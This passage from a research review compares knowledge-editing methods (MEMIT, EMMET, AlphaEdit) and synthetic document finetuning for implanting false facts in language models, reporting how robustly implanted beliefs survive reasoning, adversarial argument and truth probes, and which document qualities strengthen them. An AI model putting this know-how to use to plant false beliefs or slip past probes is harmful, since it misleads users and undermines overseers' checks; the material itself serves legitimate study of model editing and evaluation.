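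The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the new object as its answer after MEMIT edits. Only the values in the first column should be high.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" (%) | Edit "is", ask "is not" (%) | Edit "is not", ask "is" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

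Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses on all four datasets. This fits the first three rows but overstates the result for Wiki-Counterfact, another set of false edits, where the nine methods gave the new object after "is not" only 4 to 8% of the time. The main results also don't include an unedited model, so they don't show how often Llama 3 makes the same mistake with facts it learned through ordinary training.

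In a second test, the edited model had to say whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. Qwen2.5 7B with MEMIT produced the new object for 93.4% of CounterFact edits but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. The right answer is always "true", so a model that tends to answer "false" does badly whatever it has learned. EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, did better on this test than on the ordinary one, scoring 74.1% rather than 38.2% on MQuAKE.

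Despite these weaknesses, the negation results fit well with the hand-written prompts about Darrieux. The edited models gave the old answer when a prompt left out her name and the new one when it included her name, even if "not" made that answer wrong. The models and methods differed, but both results suggest that an edit can tie the answer to the name, largely regardless of the surrounding words. In a passage, that could make a model insert "English" wherever Darrieux appears.

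Neither study compares human-written tests with synthetic ones. Yang and colleagues kept the questions and changed the scoring, and Liu and colleagues changed the wording of the questions. The low scores are therefore evidence about the editing methods and the usual way of testing them, but not about whether counterfactual passages should be human-written or synthetic.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

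In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model still relies on a false fact when it has to reason with or defend that fact. They used 24 facts, ranging from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, and mostly edited Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the other studies.

Each edit started from a counterfactual passage of several paragraphs, called a universe context. It describes a world where the false fact is true, with background and consequences. The passage can specify details that a bare triple leaves out, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

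They compared three ways of implanting the facts:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **AlphaEdit.** This is a recent method in the same family as ROME and MEMIT. A language model first broke the passage into single-sentence edits.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 varied documents consistent with the passage, such as news articles and textbooks, and the researchers trained the edited model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

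The reasoning tests involved the fact only indirectly. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment budget. Prompting and document training both worked well on these tests, except on the most obvious falsehoods, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

Document training was the only method that held up when the researchers challenged the models, either by telling them that their training had included something false or by having Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents usually defended it. Letting another model, Qwen3 32B, reason for longer made almost no difference.

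One test used a counterfactual passage in a new way, by having the edited model criticize it. The model had been trained on the inverse cube law and used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when criticizing a passage that contained it. Testing the model only on physics questions would have missed this.

The researchers also examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to try to tell true statements from false ones. A standard probe usually classified the facts implanted by prompting or document training as true. A stricter probe, tested on Llama 3.1 8B, still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

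The comparison with AlphaEdit is not entirely fair. AlphaEdit needs short subjects and objects, which makes it a poor fit for detailed stories, while document training used about 20 million tokens of generated text per fact. However, giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help. Claude models also wrote most of the training documents and judged the answers. The scores exclude answers that the judge found ambiguous.

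Slocum and colleagues also tested which qualities make the training documents effective. They started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context, supported it only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Claude then revised them with a different aim each time. Making the documents consistent with the context, or more direct in stating it, substantially strengthened the implanted facts. Making them more realistic helped much less, and replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones made no difference.

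With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its results when it had to reason from the fact. Testing the edits only with direct questions would have missed most of the benefit of variety.

These findings concern the text used to edit a model. Test passages may need to be more realistic than that text, because an unfilled placeholder or an awkward sentence can change a passage's perplexity even if the model has learned the fact perfectly.
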